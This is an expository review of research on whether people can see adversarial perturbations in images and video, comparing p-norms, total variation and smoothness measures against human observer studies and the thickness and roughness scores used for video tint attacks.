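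Small pictures easily reach eight pixels per degree when enlarged. A 32-pixel CIFAR-10 photograph enlarged to 4 centimetres and viewed from 57 centimetres away spans 4 degrees, which puts pixel-by-pixel noise in the range of detail people see best. Without enlargement, a person at a desktop monitor would need to sit about 11 centimetres from the screen to see eight pixels per degree. An inspector who zooms in on a suspicious photograph also makes such noise easier to see.

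*IllusionPIN* uses this effect to protect phone users from people who look over their shoulders. Its keypad is a hybrid image, which combines the fine detail of one picture with the coarse shapes of another. The user, close to the phone, sees one arrangement of digits and someone farther away sees a different one, so no single score for the image could describe what both of them see.

### Smooth perturbations with the same cap

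Attackers became interested in coarse patterns because the leading defences of the late 2010s worked mainly against fine ones. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested how much an attack's success depends on its spatial frequencies. They used 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition, which had limited each pixel change to 16 levels.

To control the frequencies, they used the discrete cosine transform, which expresses a picture as a sum of waves from coarse to fine. They kept only the n coarsest waves in each direction, with n between 32 and 256. At 60 pixels per degree, the photographs were about 5 degrees (299 pixels) wide. At that scale, n = 128 keeps waves of up to about 13 cycles per degree along each side, and n = 32 keeps only those up to about 3, where Barten's curve peaks.

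Sharma and colleagues judged that perturbations with n = 128 or lower were perceptible at the 16-level cap, while unrestricted perturbations were imperceptible at caps of both 16 and 32 levels. The coarse patterns didn't stop anyone from recognising what was in the picture, such as a standing woman. They concluded that a small ∞-norm doesn't guarantee that a change is invisible.

They judged visibility from example pictures in the paper and did not test it with observers. A shared cap also limits only the largest change, so the coarse and unrestricted perturbations may have differed in average size. Still, the result goes in the direction that the sensitivity curve predicts.

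However, the curve doesn't explain why fine noise of 16 levels should be invisible. On plain mid-grey, one-pixel stripes of that amplitude have a contrast of about 0.27, roughly eight times the threshold at 60 pixels per degree. Viewers may have missed the noise because detail in the photographs hid it, or because its energy was spread over many frequencies. The size of the pictures probably mattered too. Shrinking a picture to fit a page makes every pattern in it finer, which hides one-pixel noise much sooner than it hides broad blotches.

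In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) reached the opposite conclusion about coarse patterns. They restricted perturbations of 224-pixel photographs in much the same way and described all the results as imperceptible, again by their own inspection. One of their settings kept the coarsest eighth of the waves in each direction, up to about 3.6 cycles per degree at 60 pixels per degree. That is close to the n = 32 setting of Sharma and colleagues, so a difference in coarseness can't explain the disagreement.

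How faint a perturbation looks probably depends on its strength. Guo and colleagues had the attack minimise the size of the perturbation rather than only keep it under a cap. The average squared change was 0.0000694 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or a typical change of about 2 levels out of 255. Sharma and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 levels.

### Does smoothing make a weaker perturbation possible?

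In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, smoother perturbations had to be larger to fool the classifier, so lower strength did not compensate for their more visible kind of pattern. The unrestricted attack needed a typical change of only 1.3 levels, compared with 2.1 for the attack restricted to the coarsest eighth of the waves and 3.2 for the coarsest sixteenth. The first two attacks always succeeded, so the comparison between 1.3 and 2.1 is at equal success. The smooth perturbations of Dabouei and colleagues were also larger than those of DeepFool.

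In both cases the attacker knew the classifier's inner workings and could calculate the most effective changes. An attacker who can only submit pictures and read the labels has to guess, and then coarse patterns can help. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) studied such an attack in *Guessing Smart*. The attack starts from a picture that already gets the wrong label and moves it step by step towards the original, trying random changes along the way. They replaced the usual pixel-by-pixel noise with Perlin noise, a cloudy pattern that graphics programmers use for textures.

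The attack counted as successful once the 2-norm of the perturbation fell below a fixed limit, equal to an average change of about 13 levels. With 15,000 attempts per photograph, it succeeded on 33% of photographs when it used pixel-by-pixel noise and 57% when it used Perlin noise. When Brunner and colleagues added two more shortcuts, the rate rose to 85%. In one example, the attack aimed to make the classifier label a photograph of a bell as an ocarina. The full method reduced the 2-norm from 18.52 to 4.78, or from about 9 levels to a little over 2.

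Another reason Brunner and colleagues give for avoiding fine patterns is that they are "easily identified and separated from the original image signal". Their evidence comes from software: the winning defences in the 2017 competition removed noise with filters or disrupted it by resizing and shifting the picture. A program can easily pick out fine noise because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually resemble each other, but a person at a normal distance may not be able to see it. The claim is well supported as a statement about software, and read that way it doesn't conflict with the judgement of Sharma and colleagues. Neither group tested it on people.

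Fine detail isn't always hard for people to see. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) describes the one-pixel attack, which drastically changes a single pixel, as arguably one of the most visible attacks. A lone bright dot contains waves of every frequency, including those people see best, and it can contrast very strongly with its surroundings.

### Smoothing that follows the image

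Zhang and colleagues wanted a perturbation that is smooth only where the photograph is smooth. It should vary gradually in a clear sky, but it may be noisy in foliage and change abruptly at the outline of a roof. An ordinary blur treats all three places alike, as does TV when applied to the perturbation.

Their method starts with an unsmoothed perturbation z and looks for a smoother version r that minimises

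α · Σ wᵢⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ)² + (1 − α) · ‖r − z‖₂²,

leaving aside a rescaling of r in the first term. The sum covers pairs of neighbouring pixels i and j. The second term keeps r close to z, and α sets the balance between the two. At α = 0 nothing changes, and values near 1 smooth heavily. Zhang and colleagues used 0.997 for photographs.

If every weight wᵢⱼ were 1, the sum would be the squared TV of the perturbation. But each weight is large when the two pixels have similar colours in the original photograph and close to zero when their colours differ a lot. For example, a row of four pixels might have brightness 200, 201, 90 and 91, where the first two are sky and the last two are roof. A perturbation of +3, +3, −3, −3 has one jump of 6 levels, so its squared TV is 36. The jump is at the edge of the roof, where the weight is near zero, so it adds almost nothing to the weighted sum. A perturbation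 of +3, −3, −3, −3 has the same squared TV, but its jump is within the sky and adds nearly 36.

The attack applies this smoothing at every step of the search. Zhang and colleagues considered adding the weighted sum as a penalty instead, but each pixel would then influence only its immediate neighbours at each step, so smoothness would take many steps to spread across the picture.

They added the smoothing to two existing attacks. The first, by Carlini and Wagner, minimises the sum of the perturbation's size and a loss. The second, PGD₂, takes steps that lower the classifier's accuracy while keeping the perturbation's 2-norm within a limit. The table shows the average 2-norm of the successful perturbations on 1,000 photographs and two classifiers.

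| Attack | InceptionV3, original | InceptionV3, smoothed | ResNetV2, original | ResNetV2, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.91 | 3.00 | 9.84 | 5.99 |
| PGD₂ | 1.80 | 2.10 | 3.63 | 4.80 |

Smoothing made the Carlini–Wagner attack's perturbations about 39% smaller on both classifiers, with almost no loss of success. This surprised Zhang and colleagues, because an extra restriction should make the smallest possible perturbation larger or leave it unchanged. The reduction probably occurred because the original attack was far from finding the smallest one. PGD₂ without smoothing found much smaller perturbations than either version of Carlini–Wagner, and smoothing made the PGD₂ perturbations larger. The reduction is therefore better evidence about how the Carlini–Wagner search behaves than about smooth perturbations in general.

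### The magnification test

To check whether their perturbations were hidden, Zhang and colleagues built a tool that exaggerates faint patterns in a single picture. It doesn't need the original for comparison, which makes it closer to an inspector's situation than a side-by-side test. For each pixel it computes

(pixel − local average) / (0.8 · local variation + 0.2 · variation of the whole picture),

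where variation means the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pixel values spread around their average. The local average comes from a bilateral filter, which averages nearby pixels of similar brightness and so doesn't blend a roof into the sky.

Dividing by the local variation exaggerates patterns in flat areas most. If the variation is 50 levels across the whole picture, 40 in foliage and 1 in clear sky, the divisor is 42 in the foliage and 10.8 in the sky. A deviation of 2 levels then comes out about four times as strong in the sky as in the foliage.

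Zhang and colleagues applied the tool to one photograph and to versions of it altered by six attacks. When magnified, the smoothed Carlini–Wagner version still looked like the original, but magnification revealed noise from other popular attacks. One attack could be identified from its noise pattern. In another comparison, the smoothed perturbation had a larger 2-norm than the unsmoothed one, yet Zhang and colleagues found it "totally invisible, even when magnified". Displayed by itself, that perturbation looked like a ghost of the photograph.

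The results are striking, but they rest on the researchers' own judgement of a few pictures. The magnifier may also favour their attack, since both assume that natural pictures are smooth between edges and both locate the edges by comparing the colours of nearby pixels. A perturbation shaped to follow those edges may therefore show up less under the magnifier. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a program might still detect statistical traces that people miss.

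### Hiding a pattern in texture

The ghostly perturbation exploits masking, in which a pattern becomes hard to see because the image around it is busy. Zhang and colleagues compare their method to digital watermarking, in which a publisher hides an identifying signal in a picture. Textures and outlines can hide a strong watermark, but even a weak one is noticeable in flat areas.

Masking depends on the scale of the texture as well as its strength. Legge and Foley (1980), in *Contrast masking in human vision*, explain their measurements with a model in which the observer detects a pattern through a channel, a part of the visual system that responds to a limited range of spatial frequencies. The channel is most sensitive at the pattern's own frequency, so texture at a similar frequency interferes most. Grass can hide fine noise, but a broad blotch across the lawn may remain visible because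 the blades are much finer than the blotch.

This is a second reason why smoothing a perturbation at a fixed strength can make it more noticeable. Smoothing moves the perturbation towards frequencies that people see better, and it can also move it out of the range where the photograph's texture would have hidden it. Both effects may have made the coarse perturbations of Sharma and colleagues easier to see.

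Masking may also explain why perturbations are much harder to see in photographs than on the plain background of a laboratory test. The volunteers in the *h-space* study did no better than chance with photographs altered by up to 4 levels, while the formula gives a threshold well below one level for coarse stripes on plain grey.

The three effects differ greatly in size. At 60 pixels per degree, stripes with a 15-pixel cycle are about 20 times easier to detect on a plain background than one-pixel stripes, so an attacker would have to cut their strength to a twentieth to keep them equally hard to see. In the bell example of Brunner and colleagues, the strength fell to about a quarter, partly because of two other shortcuts. In the best case of Zhang and colleagues it fell to about three fifths, and in the tests of Guo and colleagues and Dabouei and colleagues it rose. Real perturbations mix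 many frequencies, so smoothing them should increase their visibility by less than a factor of 20. Still, reductions in strength seem unlikely to offset that increase in most cases, and where a smoothed perturbation is harder to see, texture is probably responsible for much of the gain.

Flat areas don't hide noise the way texture does. If an attacker moves a patch of fine noise from the grass to the sky, a person may notice it immediately, though its TV is the same. A smooth perturbation in the sky can still become less visible if its cycle is longer than the one the eye is most sensitive to, which is about 20 pixels at 60 pixels per degree. By Barten's formula, a 120-pixel cycle needs nearly three times the contrast of a 20-pixel one to be seen. But a perturbation that broad requires a large, uninterrupted stretch of sky.

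## What happened when observers were tested?

Few studies of adversarial images have tested people in a way that could show which formula better predicts what they notice. The most useful is a 2019 experiment by Sen and colleagues, who built most of their perturbations so that every p-norm can be calculated with simple arithmetic. The same arithmetic gives total variation (TV), which they didn't examine.

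### A panda, a macaw and a cat

Participants saw an unaltered photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat on their own computer or tablet. They used the arrow keys to strengthen or weaken a perturbation one step at a time, and submitted the picture once they could just notice a difference. They had to compare it with the original from memory, though they could step all the way back to see the original again. Nobody told them what sort of change to expect.

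Eight of the ten perturbations changed a set of colour values, all by the same number of levels, a. They raised values below 128 and lowered the others, so a could be as large as 128 without pushing any value outside the range from 0 to 255.

| Perturbation | Colour values changed |
|---|---|
| Red value of the central pixel | 1 |
| Red value of a random pixel | 1 |
| Red dots: red values of random pixels | 288 |
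| RGB dots: all three colours of 96 random pixels | 288 |
| Red eyes: red values around the animal's eyes | 288 |
| Small block: all colours of a central 8-by-12 rectangle | 288 |
| Large square: all colours of a central 101-by-101 square | 30,603 |
| Whole picture: all colours of every pixel | 268,203 |

The other two came from attacks on the classifier Inception V3. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value by the same amount, up or down, whichever increases the classifier's error more. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps toward a particular wrong label.

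In four extra trials, the picture suddenly turned very noisy at step 20. Sen and colleagues kept only the 42 of 68 people who stopped between steps 18 and 22 in all four. Participants could give up if they saw no difference at 128 levels. They gave up in about half of the trials with a single red value, according to *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (2020), a second paper by Sen, Zhu and colleagues on the same 42 people.

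### Ruling out every p-norm at once

Suppose people notice a change once its p-norm passes some threshold. If s values each change by a, the p-norm is a · s^(1/p). Two perturbations with the same s therefore have the same norm at the same a, whatever p is, and people should begin to notice both at the same a. A single pair that breaks this rule counts against every p above zero, and nobody needs to know the threshold. (The 0-norm fails for a simpler reason. It ignores a, so making a change stronger should never make it noticeable.)

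The red dots, RGB dots, red eyes and small block all have s = 288. On the cat, the median participant noticed the red eyes at 37 levels and the red dots only at 62. On the panda, the medians were 31 levels for the RGB dots and 57.5 for the red dots. If people were equally sensitive to both members of a pair, differences this large would occur about once in 100,000 experiments for the cat and once in 5,000 for the panda. Sen and colleagues ran nine tests in all, with the significance threshold for each made nine times stricter to allow for flukes, and all nine gave evidence against the measure being tested.

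A p-norm also grows when more values change by the same amount, so people should notice smaller changes when the region is larger. They mostly did, but on the panda they noticed the large square at a median of 6 levels and the change to the whole picture only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's outline stood out against the black-and-white animal.

The experiment used only three photographs. Everyone also did the trials in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected one member of a pair more than the other. Still, order alone would have to lower a threshold by at least 40% to explain the results for the two pairs above.

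The usual cap of 8 levels was too strict in one case and too loose in another. Sen and colleagues found that the small block made the classifier label the cat a lynx from 20 levels upwards, while the median participant noticed the block only at 35. The cap rules out that attack, although many people would miss it. On the panda, people noticed FGSM noise at 4 levels, half the cap.

The panda result, a threshold of 4 levels, also casts doubt on Sharma and colleagues' judgement that unrestricted noise is imperceptible at 16 or even 32 levels. They used other photographs and attacks, and the participants here could go back to the original photograph, but the gap between 4 and 32 levels is still large.

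### Why the 3-norm came closest

With a perfect measure, all ten just-noticeable versions of a photograph would be equally far from the original. In their second paper, Sen and colleagues took the median distance for each perturbation and divided the largest by the smallest, so a ratio of 1 would be ideal. Besides p-norms, they tried three other kinds of measure:

- Earth mover's distance treats each picture as a heap of pixel values and measures how far they must shift to turn one heap into the other. It ignores where the pixels lie.
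- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares average brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows. It equals 1 for identical pictures, so the distance is 1 − SSIM.
- The network distance compares the 2,048 numbers in the last hidden layer of Inception V3.

| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 73,853 | 49,559 | 46,460 |
| 2-norm | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| 3-norm | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
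| ∞-norm | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Network distance (2-norm) | 512 | 683 | 381 |

(The paper prints 499,559 for the 1-norm on the macaw, but its other figures imply 49,559, so someone probably typed a 9 twice.)

The 3-norm was the best measure for the macaw and the cat, and the ∞-norm was best for the panda. The 2019 paper instead compared the measures by the spread of all the answers relative to the size of the original picture, and the 3-norm was best there too. None of the ratios is close to 1.

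The network distance probably did badly because the attacks were designed to disturb that same network. When people first noticed a change to the macaw image, the median network distance was 13.6 for PGD and 1.8 for the red dots.

The huge ratios for the 1-norm come from comparing the whole picture with a single red value, and the answers for single values look unreliable. For the panda, the ratios imply that the people who didn't give up noticed one altered red value at about 34 levels, a smaller change than the median participant needed to notice 288 altered values. One altered value is unlikely to be easier to see than 288, so perhaps only the sharpest-eyed participants answered, or some guessed.

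The 3-norm still does better in a comparison without the single values. On the cat image, the median participant noticed the small block at 35 levels and the large square at 12.

| Just-noticeable change to the cat | 1-norm | 2-norm | 3-norm | ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small block at 35 levels | 10,080 | 594 | 231 | 35 |
| Large square at 12 levels | 367,236 | 2,099 | 375 | 12 |
| Larger divided by smaller | 36 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

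The square contains 106 times as many values as the block, but people noticed it at about a third of the strength they needed to notice the block. The 1-norm exaggerates the effect of size, since by that measure a 106th of the strength should have been enough. The ∞-norm ignores size. The 3-norm lies between them, and by that measure the square should have needed a little over a fifth of the strength.

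These results don't support using p = 1.3 to 1.5, the range Duhme and colleagues recommend for sparse and smooth perturbations, as a guide to what people notice. For the panda, the same medians give a ratio of about 4,100 at p = 1.3 and 1,100 at p = 1.5, compared with 18 at p = 3.

### What the answers imply for total variation

Sen and colleagues did not calculate TV, so what follows is inferred from the design of their perturbations and the medians they reported. A scattered pixel differs from its four neighbours, so changing one of its colour values by a adds 4a to absolute TV. The RGB dots change three colour values in each of 96 pixels, which adds 96 × 3 × 4a = 1,152a. The 288 red dots change one value each and also add 1,152a, apart from the occasional pair that touches.

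The small block has 40 pairs of neighbouring pixels across its border. If all its values are on the same side of 128, they all move in the same direction, and the block's TV over three colours is 120a. Each pair of neighbouring values inside the block that move in opposite directions adds 2a, but the total can't exceed the 1,152a of the dots.

| Comparison | Absolute TV at a = 1 | Median levels when noticed |
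|---|---|---|
| Red dots and RGB dots, panda | 1,152 and 1,152 | 57.5 and 31 |
| RGB dots on the panda and small block on the cat | 1,152 and about 120 | 31 and 35 |
| Red dots and red eyes, cat | 1,152 and perhaps 100 | 62 and 37 |
| FGSM noise and whole picture, panda | higher for the noise | 4 and 9.5 |

The first pair is evidence against TV, as it is against the p-norms. Both sets of dots have the same TV, square-root TV and squared TV at every strength, so a threshold on any of these measures would predict that people notice them at the same strength a. But people noticed the RGB dots at little more than half the strength needed for the other dots. TV counts each colour separately, while a person sees a single speck whose brightness has changed. On an ordinary screen, red supplies only about a fifth of the brightness of white, so changing red alone makes a much fainter speck.

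The RGB dots and the block would make a better test of smoothness, because they use the same colours and differ only in arrangement. But their medians come from different photographs, the panda for the dots and the cat for the block. The red dots needed about the same strength on both photographs, 57.5 levels on the panda and 62 on the cat, so the RGB dots would probably have needed about 33 on the cat, close to the 35 for the block. At those strengths, the dots have a TV of about 38,000 and the block about 4,200. If the estimate is right, an attacker who gathered the dots into a block would cut the TV to about a ninth but make the perturbation hardly any harder to notice.

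The near tie is also slightly surprising given what is known about contrast sensitivity, because the block is coarse enough to fall in the range that people see well. The dots may have made up for that by being spread across the image. An observer could notice any one of the 96, and some would have landed in flat areas with no texture to mask them.

The red eyes come closer to contradicting TV outright. People noticed them at 37 levels and the red dots only at 62, although the eyes are the smoother pattern. Their exact outline matters little to this comparison. Two square patches of 144 pixels each, for example, would have a TV of 96a, a twelfth of the figure for the dots. But Sen and colleagues chose the cat's eyes because people tend to look there, so their data can't separate the effect of smoothness from that of attention.

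TV orders the last pair correctly. FGSM noise and the whole-picture change both alter nearly every value by the same amount, so their p-norms match at equal strength. The noise goes up and down from pixel to pixel, while the whole-picture change switches direction only where the photograph crosses the middle of the brightness range. The noise therefore has the higher TV, and people noticed it at less than half the strength. The result was similar for the macaw, where the typical change when people noticed it, measured by the 2-norm, was 2.0 levels for PGD noise and 8.5 for the whole-picture change.

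Part of this gap comes from step size. One key press strengthened the whole-picture change by a full level but the FGSM noise by only a quarter of a level, so overshooting by two presses would have added two levels to the first and half a level to the second. Most of the gap remains after allowing for this, and it fits the eye's low sensitivity to very gradual changes.

So TV seems to work for comparing noise with a broad shift in brightness. For small, local changes like the dots and the block, it is little help in predicting which one people will notice first.

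### Asking what the picture shows

A year before the arrow-key experiment, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked 399 people to label small pictures. Each person saw 25 pictures, at three sizes, and chose one of ten labels for each. One group saw the originals, another saw ordinary adversarial versions, and a third saw versions designed to mislead people as well as the classifier, with changes of about the same size as measured by the norm being tested.

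| Norm and pictures | Size of change | Correct: originals | Correct: ordinary attack | Correct: designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-norm, handwritten digits | 4.5–4.9% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| 2-norm, CIFAR-10 photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ∞-norm, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

(The last two sizes use a pixel scale from 0 to 1.)

For the digits, one of the researchers edited each image in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible, until it looked like a different digit. For the photographs, a program raised SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, in the ordinary attacks and lowered it in the misleading ones. The misleading pictures were no further from the originals by the chosen norm, so the arrangement of the changes must explain the difference between the two sets.

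If people label two pictures differently, the task shows that the pictures look different. Matching labels don't show that they look the same, because someone may see that a photograph of a frog is covered in speckle and still answer "frog". Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a study of whether an attack is inconspicuous would need another kind of question, yet they call 6 a reasonable limit for attacks that use the 2-norm, because accuracy hardly fell. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, 6 is a typical change of 28 levels. The participants who compared versions of the macaw noticed PGD noise at about 2 levels. The pictures differed in size and content, but a limit that preserves the label clearly doesn't indicate what people notice.

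Norms can also be far too strict. Sharif and colleagues point to photographs that an attacker has slightly shifted or rotated. The photographs look almost the same, but nearly every pixel value changes, and the 2-norm in two examples is at least 15.8. TV computed on the perturbation would also be high, because subtracting a photograph from a shifted copy leaves strong lines along every outline. The TV of the finished picture would hardly change, so it would be the better measure in this case.

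SSIM also had problems. A portrait scored 0.95 against the original after the researchers swapped one actor's face for another's, but only 0.87 when they instead added a little noise.

### Picking the closest copies

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, asked observers to rank images rather than label them. They showed 20 students and researchers ten small pictures of traffic signs and everyday objects, each with up to 20 altered copies that fooled a classifier. For each picture, the observers picked the five copies closest to the original.

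On average, a person's five picks differed from the group's average by 0.73 of a pick. The five copies with the smallest 1-norm differed from the group's average by 1.18 picks. Salamati and colleagues conclude that people largely agree and that the 1-norm ranks the copies differently than people do.

The agreement is more impressive if people had more copies to choose from. With 20 copies, random picks would differ from the average by 3.75 picks, so 0.73 would be close agreement, and the 1-norm would have done fairly well too. With only six copies, random picks would differ by 0.83, so 0.73 would be barely better than chance. Salamati and colleagues removed every copy that didn't fool the classifier, and they report only the maximum number that could remain, not how many did.

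A ranking also doesn't show whether observers can notice the changes. The five closest copies may all look obviously altered, or an observer may be unable to tell any of them from the original. The study provides little evidence about smoothness either. The copies were made with the same settings as another experiment in the paper, which only darkened the red, green and blue of the whole picture by different amounts. If the copies were made by the same method, they differed in colour balance and hardly at all in spatial pattern.

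In the more original part of the work, an observer takes part in the attack. The search generates a batch of altered pictures, keeps the best few and generates the next batch around them. It requires only a selection of the best pictures, not a derivative, so a person can do the choosing. In one version, the person had to choose two out of four pictures 180 times. When the search adjusted only the three colours, three rounds of choosing five out of 20 were enough.

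Salamati and colleagues thought the results looked better than those made with the 1-norm, but they didn't ask anyone else. The pictures were at most 40 pixels wide. A full-size photograph has far more values to adjust, so it would probably require more choices than anyone would have the patience to make.

### The missing test of smoothness

No study appears to compare TV, or the frame-to-frame roughness of a video, directly with how often people detect a perturbation. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) came closest. It applied 20 attacks, three of them in two variants, to six sets of pictures and measured the results with 24 formulas, but TV was not among them. It then collected 1,526 questionnaires from computer science students, each covering about 20 pictures or pairs.

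In one questionnaire, the students said whether the two pictures in a pair looked identical. They noticed a difference in 75.9% of the pairs containing an original and an altered copy, on average, and wrongly reported a difference in 5.2% of the identical pairs. Liu and colleagues ranked the attacks by each formula and by detection rate, then compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with detection rate was 0.80 for the 2-norm, 0.68 for the ∞-norm, 0.49 for the 1-norm and −0.16 for the 0-norm. The 0-norm's correlation was low because some attacks stick a patch on the picture, which changes few pixels but is easy to spot.

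These correlations were lower in two other questionnaires, where the students had no original for comparison. For attacks that spread noise over the whole picture, the correlations for the 1-norm and 2-norm still reached 0.78 and 0.75 when students had first seen some typical unaltered pictures. The correlation for the ∞-norm fell to 0.05, probably because most of the noise attacks had the same cap of 8 levels and so hardly differed by that measure.

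Strength is evidently a fair guide to how noticeable patterns are when they are similar. This is consistent with the results for the panda, macaw and cat, because the researchers made those patterns as different as they could.

Liu and colleagues also found that noise was harder to notice in busy photographs than in pictures of digits on clean backgrounds. Masking would explain this, but so could their fourfold enlargement of the small pictures for display, and the two effects are hard to separate in their data.

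Other tests with observers have also concentrated on perturbation strength or on different formulas. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether single pictures were perturbed, at several caps on strength. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues collected ratings to evaluate fifteen formulas for image fidelity in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019). *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* reports a good match between what people noticed and a distance computed by a neural network.

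Testing TV directly on still pictures might not require new observers. *Hide and Seek* includes SmoothFool, the smooth attack by Dabouei and colleagues, along with DeepFool and several other noisy attacks. With the altered pictures and the students' answers, a researcher could calculate TV as a twenty-fifth formula and see how well it ranks the pictures. The comparison would have to account for differences in strength between the smooth and noisy attacks.

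## How are thickness and roughness defined for video?

Pony and colleagues defined thickness and roughness for an attack that tints whole video frames. Thickness is the average size of the perturbation, and roughness is its average change between frames. The total variation (TV) of a tint is zero, so a viewer might instead notice the colour of the whole picture shifting over time.

### One tint per frame

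The attack adds one number to every red value in a frame, another to every green value and a third to every blue value, with three new numbers for each frame. The main target was I3D, a model that classifies the action in a clip of 90 frames, each 224 by 224 pixels. Such a clip has about 13.5 million colour values, but the perturbation has only 270 numbers.

Pony and colleagues chose tints partly because lighting can also change the colour of ordinary videos, so a viewer might mistake the attack for a lighting fault. Some earlier attacks on video classifiers had changed as few frames as possible. Pony and colleagues expected such changes to look unnatural, so their attack spreads the change over the whole clip.

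The tint can be uneven because pixel values can't go above 255. Adding 10 levels to a pixel at 250 raises it by only 5, so a white sky would change less than the ground. Thickness is calculated from the 270 numbers, not from the finished frames, so it would slightly overstate the change.

### Squared penalties and absolute scores

Let δₜ be the tint in frame t for one colour channel. The search uses two penalties:

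thickness penalty = average of δₜ²

roughness penalty = average of (δₜ₊₁ − δₜ)² + average of (δₜ₊₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₋₁)²

Each average covers all frames and all three channels. In the roughness penalty, δₜ₊₁ − δₜ is the change from one frame to the next, which Pony and colleagues say people perceive as flicker. The other term measures how much that change varies from frame to frame. It is zero when the tint rises by the same amount in every frame and large when the tint jumps up and immediately falls back, so it discourages spikes.

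The results tables use two simpler formulas:

thickness = 100 · average of |δₜ| / pixel range

roughness = 100 · average of |δₜ₊₁ − δₜ| / pixel range

On a scale of 0 to 255, 1% is about 2.5 levels. The reported roughness leaves out the term for spikes, so it is absolute TV calculated along time instead of across the picture, then divided by the number of values.

All these formulas treat the clip as a loop in which the first frame follows the last. This suits a pattern that a lamp repeats. If the clip plays only once, roughness includes a jump that nobody sees. Suppose a tint rises steadily from 0 to 7 levels over eight frames. The seven visible changes of 1 level add up to 7, and the unseen return to 0 adds another 7, so half of the roughness comes from a jump that viewers never see.

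The formulas also measure time in frames rather than seconds. Suppose a tint alternates between +1 and −1 from frame to frame in a video at 25 frames per second. Converting the video to 50 frames per second by showing every frame twice doesn't change the light from the screen, but it halves the roughness, because every other change is now zero. Roughness values are comparable only between videos with the same frame rate, and even then they don't account for people seeing some flicker frequencies better than others.

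Colour causes a similar problem. A tint of +3 in red alone has the same thickness as +1 in all three colours, yet people found Sen and colleagues' red dots harder to notice than the dots that changed all three colours. Thickness also doesn't depend on the sign of a change, so a tint that brightens all three colours can have the same thickness as one that raises some and lowers others, which mainly changes the hue.

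### Three patterns over eight frames

An example with eight frames and one colour channel shows how the penalties and the reported scores can disagree. A flicker alternates between +1 and −1 from one frame to the next. A step stays at +1 for four frames and at −1 for the next four. A flash is 8 in one frame and 0 in the other seven. For simplicity, the scores below are in levels, not percentages.

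| Pattern | Thickness | Roughness | Thickness penalty | Roughness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker: +1, −1, +1, −1, … | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 + 16 = 20 |
| Step: four at +1, four at −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Flash: one frame at 8 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 + 48 = 64 |

The thickness is 1 in all three cases because the absolute values add up to 8. The flicker changes by 2 levels eight times, so its roughness is 16/8 = 2. The step changes by 2 levels only twice, once in the middle and once on returning to the start, so its roughness is 4/8 = 0.5. The flash changes by 8 levels twice, so its roughness is also 16/8 = 2.

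The steady flicker and the single flash would have identical scores in a results table. A viewer could easily tell them apart, since the flicker is a faint shimmer throughout the clip and the flash is a single frame with eight times the tint. The penalties also separate them, and the spike term widens the gap by adding 48 for the flash and 16 for the flicker. A search that uses these penalties will therefore avoid flashes, but a reader who sees only the reported scores can't check whether it did.

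Roughness alone doesn't distinguish a slow fade from a flash either. If the tint climbs from 0 to 8 in steps of 2 and comes down the same way, its roughness is 2, the same as the flash's. Its thickness is 4, compared with 1 for the flash, so the two reported scores together make the fade look worse. The roughness penalty, however, is 8 for the fade and 64 for the flash.

Roughness can be at most twice the thickness, because the change between two frames can't be larger than the sizes of their tints added together. The ratio of roughness to thickness is an approximate guide to how fast the tint varies. It is 2 for the alternating flicker and 0 for a tint that never changes. But the flash also has a ratio of 2, so a high value can mean either constant flicker or a few isolated spikes.

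### How the penalties weigh fast and slow flicker

Pony and colleagues normally gave the thickness and roughness penalties equal weight, but the relative size of the two penalties still depends on how fast the tint varies. For a tint that follows a sine wave over time, the ratio of the roughness penalty to the thickness penalty is 4s² + 16s⁴, where s = sin(180°/N) and N is the number of frames per cycle.

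| Frames per cycle | Cycles per second at 25 frames per second | Roughness penalty / thickness penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 6 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 0.18 |
| 90 | 0.3 | 0.005 |

With equal weights, the roughness penalty exceeds the thickness penalty only for cycles shorter than about eight frames. At the same strength, a tint that alternates in every frame has a total penalty of 21 (1 for thickness and 20 for roughness), more than ten times the 1.93 for a tint with an eight-frame cycle.

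The penalty always rises with speed, even for flicker too fast for a person to see. The equal weights and the eight-frame crossover follow from the formulas and the frame rate, and nothing in the paper ties them to measurements of human vision.

### The juggler and the trade-off

The two attacks on the juggling video show what each penalty does. Pony and colleagues chose this video because it needed an unusually strong perturbation. Their supplement gives another example.

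| Video | Penalty used | Thickness | Roughness | Roughness / thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juggling balls | Thickness only | 2.97% | 4.84% | 1.6 |
| Juggling balls | Roughness only | 7.45% | 2.20% | 0.3 |
| Supplement example | Thickness only | 0.87% | 1.24% | 1.4 |
| Supplement example | Roughness only | 1.66% | 0.60% | 0.4 |

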